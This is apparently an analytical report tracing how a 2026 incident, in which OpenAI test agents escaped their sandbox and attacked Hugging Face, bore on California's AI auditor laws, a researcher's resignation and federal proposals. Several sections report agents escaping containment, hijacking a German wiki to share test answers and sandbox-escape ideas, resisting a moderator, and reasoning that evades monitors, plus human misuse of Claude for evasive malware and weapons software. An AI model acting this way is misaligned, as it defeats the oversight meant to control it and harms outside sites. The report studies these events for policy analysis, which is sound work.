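| 21 February 2025 | Introduction | Introduction |
| 26 March 2025 | Amendment turning it into an AI bill | – |
| 1 April 2025 | – | Assembly privacy committee, 11–1; amendment on 3 April |
| 29 April 2025 | Senate Judiciary, 10–0; amendment on 1 May | – |
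| 23 May 2025 | Hold in Senate Appropriations | Assembly Appropriations, 11–0 |
| 2 June 2025 | – | Assembly floor, 62–4 |
| 1 July 2025 | – | Senate Judiciary, 11–1 |
| 8 July 2025 | – | Senate Governmental Organization, 11–2; amendment on 9 July |
| 29 August 2025 | – | Hold in Senate Appropriations |
| 5 January 2026 | Amendment proposing a commission | – |
| 22 January 2026 | Senate Appropriations, 5–2 | – |
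| 27 January 2026 | Senate floor, 31–7 | – |
| 16 June 2026 | Amendment adding two tiers of standards | – |
| 1 July 2026 | Assembly privacy committee, 11–2; amendment on 2 July | – |
| **21 July 2026** | **OpenAI's disclosure** | **OpenAI's disclosure** |
| 13 August 2026 | Assembly Appropriations, 11–3; amendment | Senate Appropriations, 5–2 |
| 24–26 August 2026 | Amendments on 24 and 26 August | Amendment on 25 August |
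| 30 August 2026 | Assembly floor, 67–6; Senate agrees to changes, no votes against | Senate floor, 29–10; Assembly agrees to changes, 60–6 |
| 9 September 2026 | Signature | Signature |

The August amendments removed SB 813's commission and moved the deadline for the first important step from July 2027 to January 2028. These changes may suggest that the incident had not alarmed legislators, who might otherwise have made the bills tougher.

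The amendments to AB 1405 extended it to voluntary audits and let the state investigate misconduct by auditors, but they also delayed the registry from 2027 to 2029 and exempted licensed accountants from some of the rules. None of the amendments to either bill mentions sandboxes, testing before release or models that escape their developer's control.

The hack might have influenced one small addition to SB 813, which requires the state to consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it writes its procedures for suspending an independent verification organization. The version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection approved on 1 July had a similar list without that item. But the new item concerns the auditor's own security, and an organization that holds AI companies' secrets would be an obvious target for hackers even without the July incident.

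### Votes that changed

The Senate's votes on SB 813 are the best evidence that the incident mattered. Seven senators voted against the bill in January, and none did on 30 August. LegiScan records the August vote as 37–0 in its history of the bill and 39–0 in its list of roll calls. The Senate has 40 members, so if all seven opponents were still in office, at least four of them must have switched to yes, even on the lower count.

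But the bill they were voting on no longer included the commission or its standards, both of which had been removed by 30 August. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff had estimated that these would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Senators who had disliked a costly new state body could now vote for the bill without creating one.

The Senate also voted on AB 1405 that day, and ten senators opposed it. At least seven of them must have voted for SB 813. SB 813 is voluntary, while AB 1405 bans unregistered people from doing certain audits. That difference explains these senators' votes better than fear of escaped AI agents, which seems unlikely to lead someone to support one bill and oppose the other.

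The Assembly passed AB 1405 by 62–4 in June 2025, before the incident, and accepted the Senate's changes by a slightly narrower 60–6 in August 2026, after it. Two assemblymembers, Hoover and Patterson, did not vote on SB 813 in committee on 1 July but supported it on the floor. Hoover also did not vote on it in the Appropriations Committee on 13 August, more than three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. If the incident had persuaded Hoover, one would expect a yes vote by then. The bill was amended on 24 and 26 August, between that committee vote and the floor vote.

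AB 1405's revival is stronger evidence of the incident's influence. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in August 2025, then approved it unchanged, 5–2, a year later, when the estimated cost was still $5 million to $10 million a year. The incident is a plausible reason for the committee's change of position. Three days before the vote, Bauer-Kahan had taken part in the Assembly hearing at which a state official explained why OpenAI did not have to report the hack.

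There are other possible explanations. Illinois had made audits compulsory, and the bills' authors had asked the legislature to treat the two bills as a pair. In January, before the incident, SB 813 had also returned from a hold in the same committee. The votes alone don't show which of these mattered. A statement from a committee member about what had changed since 2025 would help a great deal.

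### What the official analyses mention

For each important vote on a bill, legislative staff write an analysis of the bill's purpose, cost, supporters and opponents. Their August 2026 analyses of SB 813 and AB 1405 do not mention OpenAI's agents or the attack on Hugging Face.

This silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the staff reused a lot of old text. The AB 1405 analyses of August 2026 still say that a federal report from March 2024 came out "last year". Their list of the technology's risks, which includes cyberattacks and AI that evades its developer's control, probably also dates from 2025, although it sounds like a reference to the July incident. McNerney's statement of purpose for SB 813 is nearly the same in the last analysis as in April 2025, even though the bill did something quite different then.

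The Assembly Appropriations Committee's analysis for 5 August is better evidence because it had been updated. It notes that Illinois had enacted its audit law and that the agency then meant to house the commission had opened on 1 July. It also reports a complaint from the state's Department of Technology that SB 813 overlapped with SB 53 and could produce competing recommendations. The analysis does not mention the OpenAI incident, although the company had admitted responsibility two weeks earlier.

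Staff gave their reason for acting in 2026 before the incident was disclosed. In the analysis for the 1 July hearing, they wrote that the lack of any audit requirement was "becoming more significant" because industry, federal policymakers and other states increasingly supported independent evaluation. The analysis of 24 August repeats this sentence without adding the incident as an example, although it was public by then and would have illustrated the problem much more vividly.

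The written case for the bills in the analyses does not rely on the incident, but legislators may have discussed it on the floor or in private.

### The expert panel

The expert panel that McNerney credited at the signing was the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which Newsom had convened. Three of its members, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, released a draft report on 18 March 2025. The draft compared AI with earlier policy problems in energy, consumer products and the internet, and concluded that the comparisons "underscore the importance of transparency, third-party auditing" and acting while there is political opportunity.

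The panel also suggested that companies and officials agree on which risks to track and how to measure them, and that outside auditors help hold every company to the same measurements. Staff quoted these passages in the April 2025 analysis of AB 1405 published by CalMatters and argued that the passages matched the bill's aims.

The report shows that third-party audits had official support in California sixteen months before the Hugging Face attack, but it does not show that the panel inspired both bills. Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 almost four weeks before the draft came out. SB 813 became an AI bill eight days after the draft, so the panel may have influenced it, but the bill's sponsor, Fathom, also had its own plan. Fathom promotes independent verification organizations and was the only organization the Senate Judiciary Committee listed in support in April 2025. Opponents wondered at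 the time whether any group "other than perhaps the sponsor" could meet the bill's requirements.

The idea also predated the panel. In its March 2024 report, the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration called independent audits central to holding AI companies accountable. Anthropic argued for a system of third-party testing the same month.

### What officials said at the signing

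In the statement StateScoop quoted, Newsom mentioned "recent incidents" without naming them. The Hugging Face attack was probably one, but Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own models, and Newsom may have meant AI incidents in general. In the same statement, he called on the federal government to pass national rules.

Sen. Jerry McNerney described it as a lesson from "just this week" that the most powerful AI systems, teamed with agents, "pose real threats to humanity", according to his office. He was probably referring to the warnings that followed Coxon's resignation. SB 813 had cleared the legislature ten days earlier, so nothing he learned that week can have affected the vote.

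Bauer-Kahan objected to AI developers evaluating the safety of their own systems, and OpenAI's handling of the June alert is a good example of the problem. The objection dates back to at least April 2025, when the committee that Bauer-Kahan chairs complained that self-testing relied on companies to act against their own interests. In June 2026, before the attack, Bauer-Kahan said that good AI policy "requires independent verification of safety".

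Reasons like these are weak evidence of why a bill passed, because politicians give them after the decision. McNerney's alarm in September could have been sincere even if the bill was written for other reasons in 2025.

A vote or an amendment is more useful because it is dated and can be compared with what the same people did earlier. If a senator opposed a bill in June and supported the same text in August, that would be fairly good evidence that something had happened in between. An amendment requiring outside checks on internal hacking tests would be even better evidence. The records of the two bills contain no such change of vote and no such amendment.

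Newsom's statement deserves more weight than the legislators' because he had to decide whether to sign the bills, and the incidents might have made another veto like that of SB 1047 harder to defend. But there was little reason to expect a veto even without the attack, since these bills required far less of AI developers than SB 1047 did, and less than SB 53, which Newsom had already signed.

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. SB 813 had reached his office at 4 p.m. the day before, and AB 1405 at 1 p.m. on the day he signed. This speed suggests that he wanted to be seen acting on AI that week, and the incidents and the week's other news may have affected his timing.

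### Support from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic endorsed the bills late. It was not among SB 813's supporters on 1 July but was by 30 August. The Senate floor analysis of AB 1405 from 26 August does not list Anthropic as a supporter, but the next evening's analysis does.

Anthropic's endorsement came after OpenAI's disclosure, at about the time OpenAI published its technical report. The final amendments, made just before the endorsement, more likely explain its timing, as the company was probably waiting to see the final text. Its letter on SB 813 describes audits as checks on internal controls "necessary for compliance with state law", a phrase that was added to the two bills on 25 and 26 August.

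Anthropic had also moved toward supporting regulation before the attack. In June it proposed compulsory outside evaluators, and in an accompanying essay its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for blocking the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. The tests would cover hacking and loss of control, both central to the July incident.

In the letter on SB 813, Anthropic argued that auditors who check legal compliance may not be able to assess an advanced model, but that independent verification organizations would have that skill and could "check the homework" of developers. It called the law a "simple but important step" and said developers still needed to face real requirements. Anthropic had mixed incentives because it competes with OpenAI and would have to follow the same rules. The binding rules it asked for would cost it much more than a voluntary system, which costs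 it very little.

OpenAI endorsed the bills only on 9 September, after the legislature had finished with both, so its endorsement can't have won any votes. In the same blog post, the company called for national rules that would be "capability-based", according to Xinhua, meaning that they would depend on what a model can do. OpenAI was under pressure over its agents and had good reason to appear cooperative, but this explains its support for the laws better than it explains their passage.

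### The case against the bills

The Business Software Alliance opposed both bills to the end. It had already asked legislators to reject AB 1405 eleven months before the incident, in *Assembly Bill 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee dated 14 August 2025.

The alliance thought it was too early for California to set up its own system. It said AI auditing lacked agreed standards, rules of conduct and enough auditors, and that the state should build on national and international standards instead. TechNet, another trade group, warned of a patchwork of state rules and pointed to similar proposals in Ohio and Connecticut. A company could end up following several conflicting sets of best practices.

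This worry about fragmentation was more persuasive before August. SB 813 no longer creates a commission to write California's own safety standards, so companies have much less to comply with, and the bill directs the state to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable. By 30 August the alliance was the only opponent listed in the Senate's analysis of SB 813. But the list of supporters had also shrunk to three, which suggests that staff had restarted both lists for the new text, so the other trade groups may not have changed their minds.

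The Assembly committee's staff had responded in 2025 to the complaint that there were too few auditors by saying that several firms already audited AI. The staff named Holistic AI, Rocket-Hire and Babl, whose businesses had developed around a New York City law requiring audits of automated hiring tools. But checking a hiring tool for bias is very different from investigating an incident like the one in July, so the alliance was right to doubt that existing firms could do the hardest work.

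The alliance also argued that outside audits do not suit every risk. It preferred impact assessments and risk management programs, in which companies generally examine their own systems. These methods may be enough for much of the ordinary business software its members sell, but they are harder to defend for internal tests of hacking ability, where OpenAI's own checks failed.

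## The resignation, the threat report and other disclosures

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for hope, not as his reason for leaving. His warning spread much further than earlier ones from inside AI companies. It also followed several days of other alarming news, including a report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in the spring, so it is hard to tell how much of the reaction to Coxon came from the July incident.

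### What Coxon wrote

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. He had little time to see how Anthropic worked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an interview published the day after he resigned, reports that he had been there for only four months and left two months before he would have received any of his shares. He still held shares in OpenAI. *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026), cites a report that he joined Anthropic in July, which would make his stay even shorter.

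He posted seven messages on X on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, when it was already 9 September in Europe. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives the later date, possibly because of the time difference. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the thread, probably by mistake, to Monday, which was 7 September.

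Coxon accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than in the press. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He thought people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they expected nobody else to act responsibly.

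Coxon mentioned the July incident in the sixth message. He thought "warning shots like the Hugging Face attack" had made it more feasible for American AI companies to agree to slow down together. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

In the interview, he said his breaking point was the pressure to win combined with the growing difficulty of monitoring AI models. He said that models now routinely notice when someone is testing them, and that the danger had been evident in the recent cyber incidents at several companies, which included the Hugging Face attack. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the race to push it to do so.

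According to Fortune (2026), the journalist Taylor Lorenz complained that Coxon offered no proof of specific negligence that anyone could correct, and predicted that such vague warnings would lead to "terrible policy". The criticism is fair if the thread is meant as whistleblowing. But most of Coxon's claims were about what people at the two companies believe, which his colleagues could confirm or deny.

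### Agreement from colleagues

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, confirmed it. He leads the company's Alignment Science team, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

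Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers could nudge models toward better behavior but had no reliable way to align them. Marks also cited the summer's incidents as evidence of danger, which Coxon's thread had not quite done. He noted that models from several developers had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that a third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

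OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution", and paddo therefore counts him among those who backed Coxon. But *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) dates a public appeal by Pachocki to Sunday 6 September. If that appeal was the same statement, Pachocki was not responding to Coxon.

These beliefs were not new. Nolan mentions a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly severe, at 5%. The estimate rose to 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists similar or higher estimates from well-known people, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

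In paddo's view, the thread went viral because senior people who still worked at the company agreed with it. This is plausible, since earlier resignations had mostly met with silence from former colleagues. If so, the July incident played a small indirect role, because Marks cited the escapes. But the colleagues' agreement is better evidence of what they believe than of what will happen, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. Nathan Lambert thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he took seriously the risk of AI-caused disasters such as attacks on infrastructure.

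### How far the post spread

Coxon's first message had about 28 times as many views as Jan Leike's resignation post, the best-known earlier one. Leike had left OpenAI with a similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma had worked on safeguards at Anthropic.

| Post | Views | Date of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | 6.1 million | Not given | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma, February 2026 | About 1 million | Within 48 hours | Lichtenberg |
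| Coxon, September 2026 | More than 115 million | 9 September | Axios |
| Coxon, September 2026 | 169 million | 13 September | paddo |

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The number of people was probably lower, because X counts views and one person can view a post several times.

By 13 September people had reposted Coxon's message 164,000 times, or about once per thousand views. Sharma's had about 5,000 reposts in its first two days, or one per 200 views. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but it suggests that X's recommendations and the news coverage accounted for much of the spread of Coxon's message.

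Lichtenberg offers an explanation that doesn't depend on the July incident. The scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" for a process in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep coming across it, and so repeat it. A cascade can start for trivial reasons, such as which accounts share a post first, and it can amplify a true claim as easily as a false one. If this happened, we can infer little from the size of the reaction about whether Coxon was right or how worried people had been beforehand.

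There is some direct evidence of the mood before the thread. On 4 September, four days earlier, Irwin (2026) wrote in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that people in AI safety were panicking about Hugging Face while the rest of America was "stuck on data centers" and surveillance cameras. Several members of Congress had asked for hearings on the hack, but no committee seemed to be preparing one. Essays about the incident by Ajeya Cotra and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had attracted attention, including from Senator Bernie Sanders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) likewise described the backlash before Coxon as mostly about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centers.

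More than six weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, the incident had not produced alarm comparable to what followed Coxon's thread, which counts against a strong version of the receptivity claim. The incident could still have made people readier to believe Coxon, as Lambert thinks, but that effect is much harder to observe than a public outcry.

### Whether the publicity was coordinated

Some skeptics suspected an organized campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three AI policy accounts shared his thread within 15 minutes, according to paddo. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who also warns about AI risk, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day.

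Coxon clearly arranged the newspaper story in advance. Lambert suspects he also asked safety advocacy groups to spread the word, but calls this normal practice and "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. Lambert doesn't think anyone involved, including Coxon, knew how many people the thread would reach. Planning explains the thread's quick start better than its final reach, because a newspaper exclusive and three helpful accounts don't usually produce 100 million views.

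Others saw fear marketing by Anthropic, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion and might want investors to think its product was immensely powerful. Coxon, however, had given up his Anthropic shares and told Axios he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Hubinger's post is easier to read as marketing, but saying that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be more likely to deter investors than attract them. The investor Azeem Azhar sensibly proposed judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether its formal filing for the share sale mentioned the risk.

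### Company leaders and the pace of AI

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to paddo, it opens with concerns about AI that improves itself, "including at Anthropic", and the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote that calls by the heads of leading AI companies for a slowdown drew even more public attention to AI risk.

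The essay is good evidence that the July incident shaped at least one company leader's public argument. But it appeared three days after Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, so it can't have influenced either law. Amodei also wanted less than Coxon, who had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". For paddo, this meant that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

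People at AI companies had been asking for a slower pace before Coxon resigned. In July, employees of several leading companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg reports more than 1,100 signatories and Nolan more than 1,300, so the list may have grown. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Lichtenberg says the letter came after OpenAI's models escaped. The July incident could therefore have influenced the September calls independently of Coxon, although worries about AI improving itself were at least as prominent in those calls.

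Companies were also still training more powerful models. On 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more capable than any it had released. It said the training began on 28 August, which was two days after it published its technical report on the July incident.

### Anthropic's threat report

Commentators who place a threat report in the signing week most likely mean Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), though not all of them make this clear. Anthropic released it on 10 September, and *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026) presented it alongside that week's debate about extinction. A report by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an Anthropic model adopted "multiple fake identities", is a less likely candidate because Irwin had already mentioned it on 4 September and it concerned a model's behavior rather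 than threats from people.

Anthropic describes operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which people used its Claude models for hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons development and other harmful purposes. Some of the main cases were:

- **Espionage:** A Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until they no longer did.
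- **Data theft:** Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers.
- **Weapons:** A team in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. After one test apparently failed, it went back to Claude within hours to find out why.
- **Surveillance:** A consultant in Mali used Claude to help build a system for monitoring 25 million phones. A China-linked operation used it to find Uyghurs in Syria who could be pressured into informing on others.
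- **Biology:** Claude refused the most sensitive requests from researchers trying to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The platform they were using then sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) adds that Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models.

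The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's own investigations, which outsiders can only partly check. Anthropic connects the Russian case to public reporting on a known hacking group, and in July Microsoft had described the same method of delivering malware through hotel WiFi. Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases and that they are not typical, so they are a poor guide to how common such misuse is.

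Neither Anthropic's overview nor its account of trends in hacking mentions the July incident, which falls outside the report's stated subject of people misusing Claude. Even when AI agents did most of the hacking in the report's cases, people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents stole, whereas no person at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The two problems call for different safeguards, because a company can stop a malicious customer by closing the account but can't use that method when its own test agents escape.

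The July incident is also unlikely to have prompted the report. Anthropic had published three similar reports in 2025, and the new one covers activity from months before OpenAI's agents escaped. It came out the day after Newsom signed the two laws, so it probably had no effect on them. It may well have added to the week's alarm about AI, but for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face.

### The German website

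Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they took over DseWiki, a small German wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board, much as they used Artifactory inside OpenAI. Reuters reported the takeover on 4 September in Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*.

The agents posted about 18,000 messages under 3,700 names they chose for themselves, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). They shared test answers and ideas for escaping their sandbox, and discussed attacking the wiki and impersonating its moderators. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) describes them as fighting a moderator's attempts to remove their posts. Ars Technica reports that this lasted six weeks, but SecurityWeek reports three months.

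An old wiki may have been useful because some old websites accept edits through GET requests, which web browsers normally use only to read pages. A sandbox might allow these requests on the assumption that they only let an agent read. The researchers behind the discovery, whom Willison quotes, asked an AI model called Kimi K3 what kinds of software might accept edits this way, and its answers included early wikis. This shows that an agent could have worked out where to look, but not that OpenAI's agents reasoned this way.

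OpenAI's silence may have been as damaging as the hijacking. Reuters reported that company officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. If so, they probably knew about it when OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. In that report, OpenAI stated that Hugging Face was the only outside platform the agents broke into. The statement covered only the July incident, so it could be accurate and still give readers the wrong impression. According to CPO Magazine, the researchers also said that OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the wiki after the agents began posting.

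OpenAI at first told reporters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website, used it to collaborate on benchmarks* (2026). It later acknowledged what it called a misalignment incident. Soon afterwards, on 9 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that the agents had reached more sites.

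The California legislature had finished with both auditor bills five days before Reuters published its story about the German website, so the story cannot have affected the votes. Its effect on public opinion is harder to separate from that of the July incident. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, stressed how closely the two incidents resembled each other. A story about strange posts on an obscure wiki would probably have received much less attention if the Hugging Face incident had not come first. But by the time Coxon posted, readers had also learned that the July attack was not a single lapse and that OpenAI had not disclosed a related incident.

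### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the evening of 3 September, hours before the German website story broke. Irwin reported that the model was much more capable than its predecessors but also much harder to monitor, and that some OpenAI employees were "deeply concerned". Transformer, which published Irwin's article, also ran a piece that week on "neuralese", which is reasoning that a model does in its internal calculations instead of in words people can read.

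This mattered more because the monitoring OpenAI had promised after July depends on reading models' written reasoning, as METR and Redwood's investigation did. If a model does more of its thinking outside its written reasoning, monitors and later investigators have less evidence. OpenAI had released a model likely to weaken its main new safeguard, eight days after describing that safeguard in detail.

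Coxon also gave the growing difficulty of monitoring as one of his two reasons for leaving, although he was speaking about AI models in general. His complaint fits Astra better than the July agents, whose reasoning investigators could read.

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. That evening, Coxon warned that AI systems would soon be able to "revolutionize any field overnight". The announcement gave readers who had just seen it a reason to take the warning seriously, even if they had never heard of Hugging Face.

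## Federal bills and official actions that followed

Commentators who mention a Senate bill in the week of the signing most likely mean the one that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating. People close to the talks attributed that bill largely to Coxon's resignation. The July incident is much more clearly connected to a proposed ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September, the week before the signing. Some commentators may still have meant the ban. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026), an Associated Press story of 10 September, reported that Sanders had announced it "this week".

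### The Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune bill

A bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar all supported would have had a good chance of reaching a vote, because Thune is the Senate majority leader, Cruz chairs the Commerce Committee and Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of 10 September that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week.

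*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized Reuters' reporting on the draft on 14 September, when the senators had published no text. Under the draft, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, possibly including the two Newsom had just signed.

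The power to block releases would not have stopped the July incident, because OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage. The duty of care might have applied, but a company could argue that an internal prototype is not a product.

Cruz wrote on X that the three senators were working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which are different from agents escaping a sandbox. Klobuchar spoke more generally of "commonsense guardrails", according to LaCasse.

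The resignation can't be the whole explanation either. Gold's story appeared less than two days after Coxon's first message, and three senators from two parties could hardly have started and nearly finished a bill in that time. Cruz had also canceled a markup, a committee session for amending and voting on bills, before the August recess because he wanted to focus on child safety, so AI legislation was apparently on his committee's agenda before Coxon resigned. The Hugging Face attack might have influenced that earlier work, but nobody involved has said so on the record.

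On 11 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that negotiators disagreed about how far to go. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. Punchbowl reported that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on hold at one point, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service.

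On 16 September, Everett and Gold wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. By the end of the month, they had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) that the talks had stalled. On 9 October, Hashim and Irwin wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that the bill was still a long way from a deal, and that they expected Congress to pass none of the AI bills that year.

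### The superintelligence ban

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as an AI system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks or can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

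This bill would have applied to the July agents more clearly than the Klobuchar draft. The new agency would monitor advanced AI systems at every stage, presumably including training and internal testing, and would supervise the removal of abilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". The pause alone would probably have stopped OpenAI from training the research model, but it is a very broad remedy for a sandbox escape because it would also have stopped most of the company's other work on advanced models.

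In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Sanders's office recounted the July escape, quoted three of the agents' messages, and stated that the bill "addresses these recent events". It also cited break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models, new viruses that people had created with AI, and AI companies' earlier promises to stop development if it became unsafe.

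The announcement came five days before Coxon resigned, so the resignation cannot have prompted it. Its details came mostly from METR and Redwood's investigation of 26 August, although it wrongly dated their discovery to July. According to Irwin, Sanders had also called for an immediate pause and a permanent ban in response to Ajeya Cotra's and Dwarkesh Patel's essays about the incident. This is the best evidence that the July incident helped produce a particular federal bill.

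On 10 August, Representative Casar led dozens of members of Congress in demanding more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent security failures. A letter to OpenAI published by his office called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules "to prevent an incident like this one". On 2 September, the day before he and Sanders announced the ban, Casar told OpenAI that its response was insufficient because it had not released the logs he had asked for, according to Representative Casar's office (2026).

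Hashim and Irwin described the ban in October as a radical position that was gaining support. It had not become law by early December.

### Hawley's inquiry and other letters to OpenAI

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack the week California's AI auditor laws were signed. *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with 16 questions about the incident and the company's response. Hawley also requested a wide range of documents, including OpenAI's internal policies, and set a deadline of 1 October.

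Hawley wrote that he was acting on the findings of OpenAI's August report. He called it "reckless" that the company had not done more once its researchers knew what the agents were doing, and complained that the report left out important details. He also accused OpenAI of giving METR and Redwood too little information about what led to the attack and what followed it (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

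In the letter, Hawley also addressed the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. He quoted their estimate of the risk that AI could kill everyone and wrote that the investigation would cover "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

Kapko dates the letter to Tuesday 8 September, but the copy published with that article has 9 September in its file name. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a Reuters story, also gives 9 September. The later date is more plausible because Hawley used Hubinger's reply to Coxon, who did not post until Tuesday evening. Hawley could have asked most of the 16 questions as soon as OpenAI published its report two weeks earlier. His subject therefore seems to have come from the July incident, though the resignation may have affected when he wrote.

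Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent Altman a separate letter on 9 September. The letter, published by Blumenthal's office (2026), covered the Hugging Face attack, the hijacked German website, the limits on METR and Redwood's access, and the release of GPT-6 Astra. It did not mention Coxon. Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment. He also asked when the company's Safety and Security Committee, which advises its board, had learned of the breaches.

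Blumenthal argued that OpenAI's conduct "demonstrates the need for vigorous, mandatory independent auditing", which his own Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. Few officials have made this argument so directly, but it is an argument for compulsory audits, which California's two laws do not require. He also seems to have overstated one finding when he said that agents planned to sacrifice themselves as decoys. METR and Redwood mainly described agents accepting experiments likely to ruin their own scores, and found that the agents seldom tried to hide from people.

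Blumenthal and Hawley soon pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, cited the Hugging Face attack when he called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess OpenAI's models.

Some House members had acted much sooner. In a letter dated 31 July, they requested a briefing on the attack and on OpenAI's apparent failure to detect it in real time (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Such letters are better evidence of members' concerns than of what moved legislation, since a letter asking about the attack has to mention it. Irwin reported that the summer's requests for hearings had vanished, in one congressional staffer's words, "into the August recess void". The Senate was still in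 recess throughout the signing week.

### Kill switches and blocked votes
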